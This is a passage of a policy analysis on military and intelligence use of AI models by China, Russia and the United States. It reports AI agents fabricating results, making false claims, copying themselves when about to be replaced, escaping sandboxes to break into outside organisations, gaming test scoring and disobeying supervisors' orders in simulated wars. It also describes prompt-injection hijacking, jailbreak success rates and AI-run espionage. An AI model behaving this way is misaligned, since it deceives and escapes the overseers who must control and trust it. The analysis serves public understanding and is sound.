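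The ChatBIT researchers were more cautious than the headlines about them. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, notes that the researchers called existing language models unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence (intelligence from public information) because the models made up too much.

### Purchases that specify DeepSeek

PLA buyers turned to DeepSeek soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to the company in procurement documents from the PLA and the defence industry, although some documents appeared more than once. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published that October, counted dozens of separate documents over six months. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of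 what the PLA buys. Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, although they do not win most military AI contracts in general.

Two of the researchers behind the study of purchase requests, McFaul and Bresnick, give more detail about the requests in their April 2026 article *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 one PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another document specified DeepSeek for directing a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third for "psychological attack" and propaganda. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attack and defence. The range was to be capable of "intelligent attack", though this doesn't show that the unit had used the model against a real network.

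In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle called the P60. The Jerusalem Post reports that it uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. A large language model would be slow and unreliable at steering a vehicle at that speed, so DeepSeek more likely interprets orders or plans routes while other software steers. Combat support also includes many tasks that involve no shooting, such as carrying ammunition.

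Some models described as Chinese were built from American ones. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a model from Alibaba. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further, since DeepSeek's main models have 671 billion parameters.

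Like Meta, DeepSeek once prohibited military use, in the licence for its V3 model of December 2024. A month later it released R1 under a standard licence with no such clause. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. That may be true, but the purchases are poor evidence for it, because a contractor can download the models and install them for the PLA without DeepSeek's help.

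### Doubts among the users

Some Chinese specialists who have written about DeepSeek have found faults that matter to a commander. The Jamestown Foundation cites complaints that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". A program with that fault might recommend attacking ships that its commander wanted to leave alone. Evaluators at defence research institutes also worried about unpredictable delays and about tests too small to support firm conclusions. Even supporters of DeepSeek in aircraft design and at the National University of Defense Technology wanted military-grade verification and oversight that preserved human authority.

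These articles also call for some caution. One set of experts reportedly considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred V3 as more compact, but the full versions of the two models are the same size. The experts may have meant smaller derivatives, or they may have misunderstood the products. According to another article, DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. PLA writers are clearly interested in these models, but an article in a military journal doesn't guarantee that its authors have tested one on a drone.

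China's police have also adopted DeepSeek. They are experimenting with using it to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, but so far they mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The Jamestown Foundation describes Chinese adoption overall as at an early stage.

### How the PLA changes the models

Both the PLA and the defence industry seem to prefer models trained further for military work. The most detailed design Haver found is in a patent that a Norinco research institute applied for in October 2024. Its engineers start with ChatGLM, a family of open models from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu. They turn intelligence from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical studies of weapons into nine datasets. Military specialists check and add to the training examples. Because the training data doesn't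 cover later events, a separate store of recent intelligence, updated in real time, supplies facts for each question. Templates then give the model a role, such as a battlefield analyst who must identify what a commander needs to know about the enemy.

Other patents had narrower aims. The Academy of Military Science wanted to turn English-language websites into accurate Chinese briefings. DataExa, a contractor, proposed retraining an Alibaba model so that it would invent fewer military facts. Part of the Academy described using GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI does not offer in China, to help build a database of political and economic events.

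The engineers behind these patents mostly wanted more accurate facts, cheaper work and a model that understood military language, and none of the patents gives removing refusals as its purpose. Retraining may remove refusals anyway, since Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless material can weaken them. Published safety tests normally use the public version of a model, so they reveal little about a version that a PLA laboratory has retrained.

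Political restrictions could survive this training and do more harm in intelligence work than in targeting. If an analyst asked whether Taiwanese soldiers would keep fighting after a blockade, a model trained to treat unification as popular could give a confident but badly wrong answer. Haver warns that models built to conform to Party ideology could make Chinese intelligence less objective. Within the security services, however, researchers at the People's Public Security University argued in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Party's ideological leadership. They would presumably want a spy agency's model to have more political restrictions, even if that made it less accurate.

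The extent of actual use is unclear. TRS, another contractor, claims that customers for its DeepSeek-based open-source intelligence model include the PLA's National Defence University. Haver did not test such claims and notes that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate. Apart from these claims, she identified three likely cases of the PLA or defence industry buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence work, and fifteen more that she could not confirm.

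### The campaign called GTG-1002

One espionage campaign left better evidence because it ran on an American company's service. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators used Claude, a restricted American model, for work that Anthropic forbids.

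Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the move from examining a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials to go further, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

These approvals took little time. In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person reviewed its findings in 2 to 10 minutes. In another, it worked for 2 to 6 hours and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. If each of six decisions took 20 minutes, a campaign would need two hours of an operator's attention, and 30 campaigns would need 60 hours. The operators approved stages instead of every action, which avoided most of the delay that reviewing each action would cause. A Western service with a similar rule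 would be only slightly slower than them. Its lawyers might take much longer than 20 minutes, but that delay would come from how the service organised its reviews.

The operators probably kept those decisions for practical reasons. A noisy attack on the wrong system could expose the whole campaign, and Claude's reports were too unreliable to act on unchecked. Claude often overstated its findings, and it sometimes invented data, claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Checking its results used up some of the time the operators had saved. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

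Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as important as Anthropic suggested, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database (2025). Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the attackers got so much more out of the model than other people could. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also noted that AI companies could benefit if customers relied on AI for defence.

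The 80% to 90% figure is less precise than it sounds, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and could see only what passed through Claude. If the group's officers spent a month choosing targets or used other software to study them, the estimate would not include that work. The company published no technical traces for other defenders to look for in their networks. It also did not name the Chinese service responsible or give its evidence for blaming the state. Its account of the model's errors is easier to believe, because a company has little reason to publicize its product's fabrications.

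Anthropic was able to close the accounts of the group GTG-1002 and warn many of its targets because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. An intelligence service could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though it would have to accept a weaker model.

### A Russian service and a Chinese model

Russian hackers had tried an open-weight model by July 2025, though they did not run it on their own machines. That month CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, reported that emails to Ukrainian government officials carried malware called LAMEHUG. It attributed the emails, with moderate confidence, to APT28, which Western governments identify as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. Those commands collected information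 about the infected computer and copied documents.

In November 2025 Google's threat researchers described the malware as the first they had observed querying a language model in a live operation. Its use of AI was modest, since a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, and Qwen did not choose the victims or plan the campaign. Having a model write the commands may have made the malware harder to recognise, because their exact wording could vary. But the malware had to reach Qwen through the website of Hugging Face, an American company that could block its access.

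With LAMEHUG, apparent Russian spies used a Chinese model on an American service, a few months after Putin called for domestic, protected AI in military command systems. The case also suggests that a government may not need to persuade a developer to supply an unrestricted model. The operation could have happened without Alibaba knowing, and listing the files on a computer is a routine task that a programming model is unlikely to refuse.

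### Copies of American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Michael later complained to senators about this technique, which is called distillation. Anthropic argued that models trained this way would probably lack its safeguards, and that foreign companies could pass the abilities to their countries' armies, spies and police.

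Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, but only about 150,000, or 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, whose models the PLA seems to prefer. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have had much effect. Other critics called the complaint hypocritical. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, accused Anthropic of stealing training data.

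The accusation of hypocrisy doesn't answer the security argument, but Anthropic did not show that the PLA or a Chinese spy agency had used a model trained by distillation. McFaul and Bresnick describe models that the PLA wants as "reportedly distilled" from American ones and do not examine the reports. Distillation also doesn't make a model free of restrictions, and DeepSeek may have used it to add one. According to Anthropic, the company asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

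### The limits these users escape

The evidence is strongest for the claim that rival forces can escape a supplier's limits. A PLA laboratory that downloads Qwen or DeepSeek can ignore the licence, and no company can cut off its access. American forces have also been trying to remove suppliers' limits, by negotiating contracts that allow any lawful use. The PLA's approach is quicker, but it limits the PLA to models with published parameters or models that a Chinese developer will provide.

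The requests for Tibet and for scanning people's online activity suggest that rival services have broad permission to use AI for surveillance and deception. The public record on lethal force includes drones, targeting software and plans to coordinate swarms, but no order that allows them to attack without approval. GTG-1002 kept people in charge of the main decisions in its operation, although as far as anyone knows, no foreign company or court required it to.

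Nobody in these cases appears to have wanted a disobedient system. The PLA's writers treated aggressive targeting advice as a fault, and the GTG-1002 operators had to check Claude's output for fabrications. There is also no sign that China has deliberately capped the capability of its military models, although scarce chips may have a similar effect. The laboratory that wanted H100s asked for sixteen, while leading American companies train their models on tens of thousands or more.

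## Whether Chinese developers can make their models obey

PLA writers have complained about language models that flatter generals or recommend too many attacks, so the PLA presumably wants models that do what its officers intend. PLA laboratories often start from open-weight models published by a few Chinese companies, so whether the PLA can get such models depends largely on those companies. Outsiders can download and test the same open-weight models, although the results may not hold for versions the PLA has retrained.

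### Harmful requests and planted instructions

Most published safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. For example, testers ask it for a phishing email, then ask again with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusal. A model that complies is a problem for a company with a public chatbot, but seldom for an army, because its soldiers are allowed to make such requests.

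Hijacking is a failure for any operator. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails, documents and web pages it reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its operator. Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer tells an agent to summarise 5,000 emails stolen from the Philippine navy, and one contains a hidden line telling the agent to send its files to an address in Manila. If the agent follows that line, it is acting for the Philippines instead of China. Intelligence services are especially exposed because much of what they read comes from people who want to deceive them.

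### What American government testers found

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

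R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A PLA commander could ignore that result but would have good reason to worry about the hijacking.

CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the rivalry between the United States and China. Its evaluation followed an order in President Trump's AI plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. But its later work was more favorable to a Chinese developer, which makes it easier to trust.

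In July 2026 the center examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The company, formerly called Zhipu, helped create the ChatGLM models that a Norinco institute proposed to retrain for military intelligence. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers put each model to work in a simulated office and hid instructions in the office's emails, calendar and documents. They had 31 publicly available attacks and four malicious tasks, and used practice cases to pick the attack that worked best on each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

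The testers then used software that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American models with private weights. The test covered only one malicious task. It also compared products more than training methods, because the American models ran with the filters used in their public versions and the Chinese models ran with none. A military laboratory could add its own filters.

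American models are also vulnerable to attack. In early experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that the best standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best tailored attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also advised testers to account for repeated attempts, since a real attacker can keep trying.

A lead in security is worth less when an attacker can try many times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1% chance of hijacking one agent and a 12% chance of hijacking another. If attempts are independent, ten of them give the attacker about a 10% chance of hijacking the better agent and a 72% chance of hijacking the worse one. After 100 attempts, the chances are 63% and almost 100%. The twelvefold difference therefore helps a lot against a criminal who tries occasionally, but much less against an enemy intelligence service that can plant hundreds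 of documents.

Chinese models remain much looser about harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to build working attacks on browser software when testers stated no malicious purpose. In a joint British and American test, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from trying to build such attacks or break into a simulated company network (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

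CAISI's newest assessment, from September 2026, covered the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers ran their own tests and got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with the government tests. A Chinese hacking unit could remove safeguards anyway, so weak ones only save it that work.

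### Models that break their instructions

A model can also disobey its operator without an attacker's help. The security firm Irregular repeatedly found GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after testers had explicitly told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model was able to reach correct answers this way, but only by breaking the rules of the test. In other trials, it completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once and refused none of them. An officer would be glad that it was willing to attack, but alarmed that it disregarded instructions.

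Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Developers train agents by scoring their work, and an agent can learn to raise its score without doing what the developers wanted. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026), describes a boat-racing game from 2016 in which an OpenAI agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. A drone program that earned points for every burning vehicle its camera recorded might learn to attack wrecks that were already on fire.

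Better scoring can reduce the cheating, but Alibaba's Qwen team doubts anyone can eliminate it. In a June 2026 paper that Colville quotes, the team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective."

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their boundaries, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). In one experiment, researchers from Beihang and other universities told agents what their products could do, then had them bid for contracts. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's model, 84% with DeepSeek's and 88% with Moonshot's. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, those rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The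 American models in the test produced similar results.

Another study gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Chinese and American models alike sometimes guessed at answers or fabricated files instead of reporting that the task had failed, even though they had information showing that it had. An intelligence agent that behaved this way could lose its satellite feed and still send headquarters a made-up report on enemy ships, much as some officers invent readiness figures.

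Models have also disobeyed orders in simulated wars. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Models from more than one country disobeyed. However, the models are now old, and they were choosing actions in a written scenario.

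### Whether political training damages the code

Political training shows that Chinese developers can change a model's behaviour when the state insists. As Ball and Hackemann explain, a company can filter the training data, reward approved answers or add rules that apply when the model runs. But none of this teaches the model to stop on command.

The training may even make a model less useful to its user. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Its researchers worded each of 50 programming tasks in 121 ways and ran every prompt five times, for 30,250 runs. They used the downloaded model, so the filters on DeepSeek's public service could not have affected the results.

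Without the added wording, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, although the location should have made no difference to the code. That is a relative increase of 43%, and CrowdStrike reported increases of up to 50%.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases. In some of these, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it, so it apparently could have obeyed the user.

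CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to treat certain subjects as bad had unintentionally made its other work on those subjects worse. Training a model to write insecure code can also change how it behaves on other subjects. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

But political training may not be the cause. Hackers have long targeted Tibetans and Uyghurs, so web pages about software for these groups often concern spyware and hacked sites, and a model could have learned to associate the names with bad code. Irrelevant details in a prompt can also worsen a model's output. CrowdStrike found milder faults when it asked R1 for similar software for a football fan club, which counts against this explanation, but it is only one comparison. Some of the 121 variations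 would also have high rates by chance, so picking out the largest increases would exaggerate the effect. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to sabotage code.

Another company's work suggests that political training reduces a model's general ability little, if at all. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided, and reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. Perplexity did not measure the security of the code R1 wrote. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them with political material, and give both the same programming tasks.

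For most users, eight extra faulty programs in every 100 would be a nuisance. The PLA would run into the problem more often, because its work routinely involves Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. It could replace place names with code words in its prompts or retrain the model, but only if its engineers knew about the fault.

### Safety research in China

Chinese researchers have done a good deal of work on AI that escapes control, some of it at the institutions that build the models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It covers loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and misuse for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons. It recommends "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not let a model cross.

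The laboratory's researchers then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for copying themselves and for strategic deception, but some reasoning models passed it. Those models are now more than a year old, and no company has to follow the framework.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Z.ai joined American companies in promising to publish thresholds for severe risks by February 2025. It is not known to have met that deadline. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments that cover testing by simulated attackers.

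Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its description of *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The delay shows that Z.ai took the danger seriously, but Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards afterwards.

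Some studies report that AI systems linked to Alibaba took alarming actions without being told to. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that a system running on an Alibaba model copied itself to another computing environment after finding out that it was about to be replaced. A year later, the developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside machine and used their computers to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it.

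DeepSeek, apparently the PLA's favourite supplier, has also had trouble with its agents. It said in September 2026 that agents in training had tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards while looking for answers. Colville adds that DeepSeek's model reached GitHub, a code-sharing site, although the company had denied it access, and brought down some internal systems. DeepSeek responded by tightening access controls. Alibaba researchers who compared several companies' models found GLM-5.3 the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run an agent. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried, and the researchers did not measure how often either model succeeded.

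Chinese officials are paying attention to whether AI can be controlled. On 14 September 2026, China's internet regulator oversaw the release of a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of agents that deceive their testers or exploit weaknesses in sandboxes. Later that month, Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under Beijing's city government, argued in a Central Party School newspaper that nobody should build or deploy superintelligent AI until it is guaranteed to be controllable. The newspaper's readers are Party cadres, including people who may one day decide what the army buys.

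Neither Reuters nor Colville found evidence that a Chinese AI agent had escaped and harmed an outside organisation. Beijing may still know of cases that outsiders don't, because rules from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

Chinese agents may also be less able to escape. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September that Chinese developers might need to make more progress before they ran into such cases. American estimates of China's lag range from about four months, for GLM-5.3's hacking ability, to about eight months, which is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those gaps hold, Chinese developers would match OpenAI's July 2026 agents between November 2026 and March 2027.

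### Break-ins by American agents

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing for hacking skills. They escaped their sandbox through an internal software service with internet access, then broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR, which tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which suggests that reward hacking was again a large part of the cause.

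Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that two Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

OpenAI agents also entered Australian government websites without authorisation, including a health portal. The company's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and accepted that OpenAI should have told the government sooner, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026).

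AI agents from American companies carried out all the confirmed intrusions into outside organisations. This doesn't prove that American agents are worse behaved, because American companies have the most capable agents and have told the public more about their failures. Even so, in the Hugging Face case, the public learned of the break-in from the victim before OpenAI published its account.

According to The News International's *Chinese AI model's role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped identify and stop the rogue OpenAI agent. The article linked this to a concern that refusals in American models hamper legitimate security work and push defenders towards open models. On that account, the less restricted model was more useful to a defender, and the agent it helped stop came from a company known for its safety work.

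### When neither side's AI is reliable

The contrast between an aligned defender and an unaligned rival fits the United States and China much less well than it fits Byrnes's imagined runaway AI. Public evidence suggests that the best American models resist hijacking better than the best Chinese ones, but agents from both countries cheat on tests and fabricate results. This gap in resistance could also change quickly, since GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack in its test less than a year after DeepSeek's poor results.

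Poor alignment would also make a rival easier to fight in some ways. If AI agents working for Chinese intelligence more readily followed instructions hidden in what they read, American officers could plant false orders for them in documents they expected China to steal. Making a model harder to hijack therefore helps an army in the same way as securing its radios, by keeping the enemy from issuing false orders. This work takes time during development but need not slow anyone down in combat.

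Other failures would endanger both sides. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Chinese commanders would have had a week to decide whether the United States had attacked them, and OpenAI could not yet have told them it was an accident.

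## What the United States, China and Russia allow their military AI to do

The United States publishes more of its rules on military AI than China or Russia does, so a comparison of written limits reveals much more about American loopholes than about Chinese or Russian ones. A state can also restrict some uses far more than others, for example by keeping people firmly in charge of nuclear weapons while placing almost no limits on its hackers. The table shows the main public limits as of early December 2026.

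| Action | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Promises of human control, including one made with China in 2024 | The same 2024 promise, and a policy of no first use | No comparable public promise |
| Killing with other weapons | Senior review of most autonomous weapons, but no ban | A proposed UN ban on a very narrow class of weapons | A general concept of human control |
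| Attacking foreign networks | Mostly classified orders | No published military rule on AI | No published military rule on AI |
| Surveillance at home | Constitution, courts and a ban on "unlawful" surveillance | Police approve their own operations | Court orders that are easy to bypass |

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons and does not require a person to approve each shot. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment, which could be a commander's decision to launch a drone over a certain area for an hour.

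Suppose the US Navy wanted a drone that searches a stretch of sea for enemy warships and attacks any it finds. Three senior officials would have to approve the project before development began, and three would have to approve the drone before it entered service. The second group would check that tests had shown the drone working as intended against an enemy who adapts. If the drone couldn't finish its attack within the time and area its commander had set, it would have to break off or ask for new instructions.

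Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including human-supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, but not the legal check, when there is an urgent military need.

Tan argued in July 2026, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, an operator might mark a tank and then lose contact with his drone. The drone then loses sight of the tank behind a barn and detects another on the far side. If it attacks the second tank, it is hard to say whether the operator selected that target, and the answer could determine whether the drone's design needed a senior review.

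President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but it is not clear that he met the deadline. The Pentagon had already quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

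A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes the future. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon still has not released it, so the United States, like China, is secretive about its targeting rules.

The Pentagon is also planning a new command for such weapons. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in September in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for its planners (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress could impose firmer limits by law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human accountability and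 judgment, but neither had passed by late November (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump makes the claim about unrestricted rivals more directly than most Pentagon officials do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he accuses unnamed competitors of using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties." He gives no evidence, but presidential orders seldom do. He also tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI, including "governance and policies" that pose a threat, so his officials may think they know too little about it.

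Readers of the memorandum disagree about how it changes American policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points instead to the memorandum's testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance, which earlier Trump directives had not included. The two articles focus on different restrictions. The memorandum is fairly strict about requiring AI systems to obey the government. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. It adds little to existing law on what the government may order these systems to do.

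President Trump's memorandum may have removed some limits. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came with a list of forbidden uses. Agencies could not remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and could not track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the list. It also orders a replacement policy and a classified annex, and either could contain similar bans.

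Trump's order is strictest with suppliers. Companies must not be able to disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. By then, the Pentagon had been in a dispute with one such company for months.

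### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a court petition from Anthropic. That September, the department insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Negotiations failed, and on 4 March 2026 Hegseth sent the company two notices, each under a different law, labelling it a supply-chain risk.

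Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better engineering could remove. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which a more reliable model would make worse. Amodei had also argued in February that existing law permits too much. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a contract for all lawful uses would let them use AI to combine those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

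The courts have split over the two notices. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

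The difference is partly in the laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

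The dispute was about which uses Anthropic would permit, but Katsas treated the supplier's limits as a threat to the operator's control. A dictator might similarly fear a hidden trigger in a model he had bought, though Anthropic had announced its restrictions. The ruling keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but not the rest of the government, and it does not settle whether a fully autonomous weapon is lawful. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November.

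Directive 3000.09 and the surveillance laws limit American forces more than a company's refusal does, because they apply whoever supplies the model. Still, Anthropic was able to sue the US defence secretary and won one of two cases, while a Chinese developer in its position could hardly have sued its own defence minister.

### China's five conditions

At the UN, China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its July 2022 working paper lists their five characteristics. They are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout their task, and cannot be stopped once started. They also kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets, and they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

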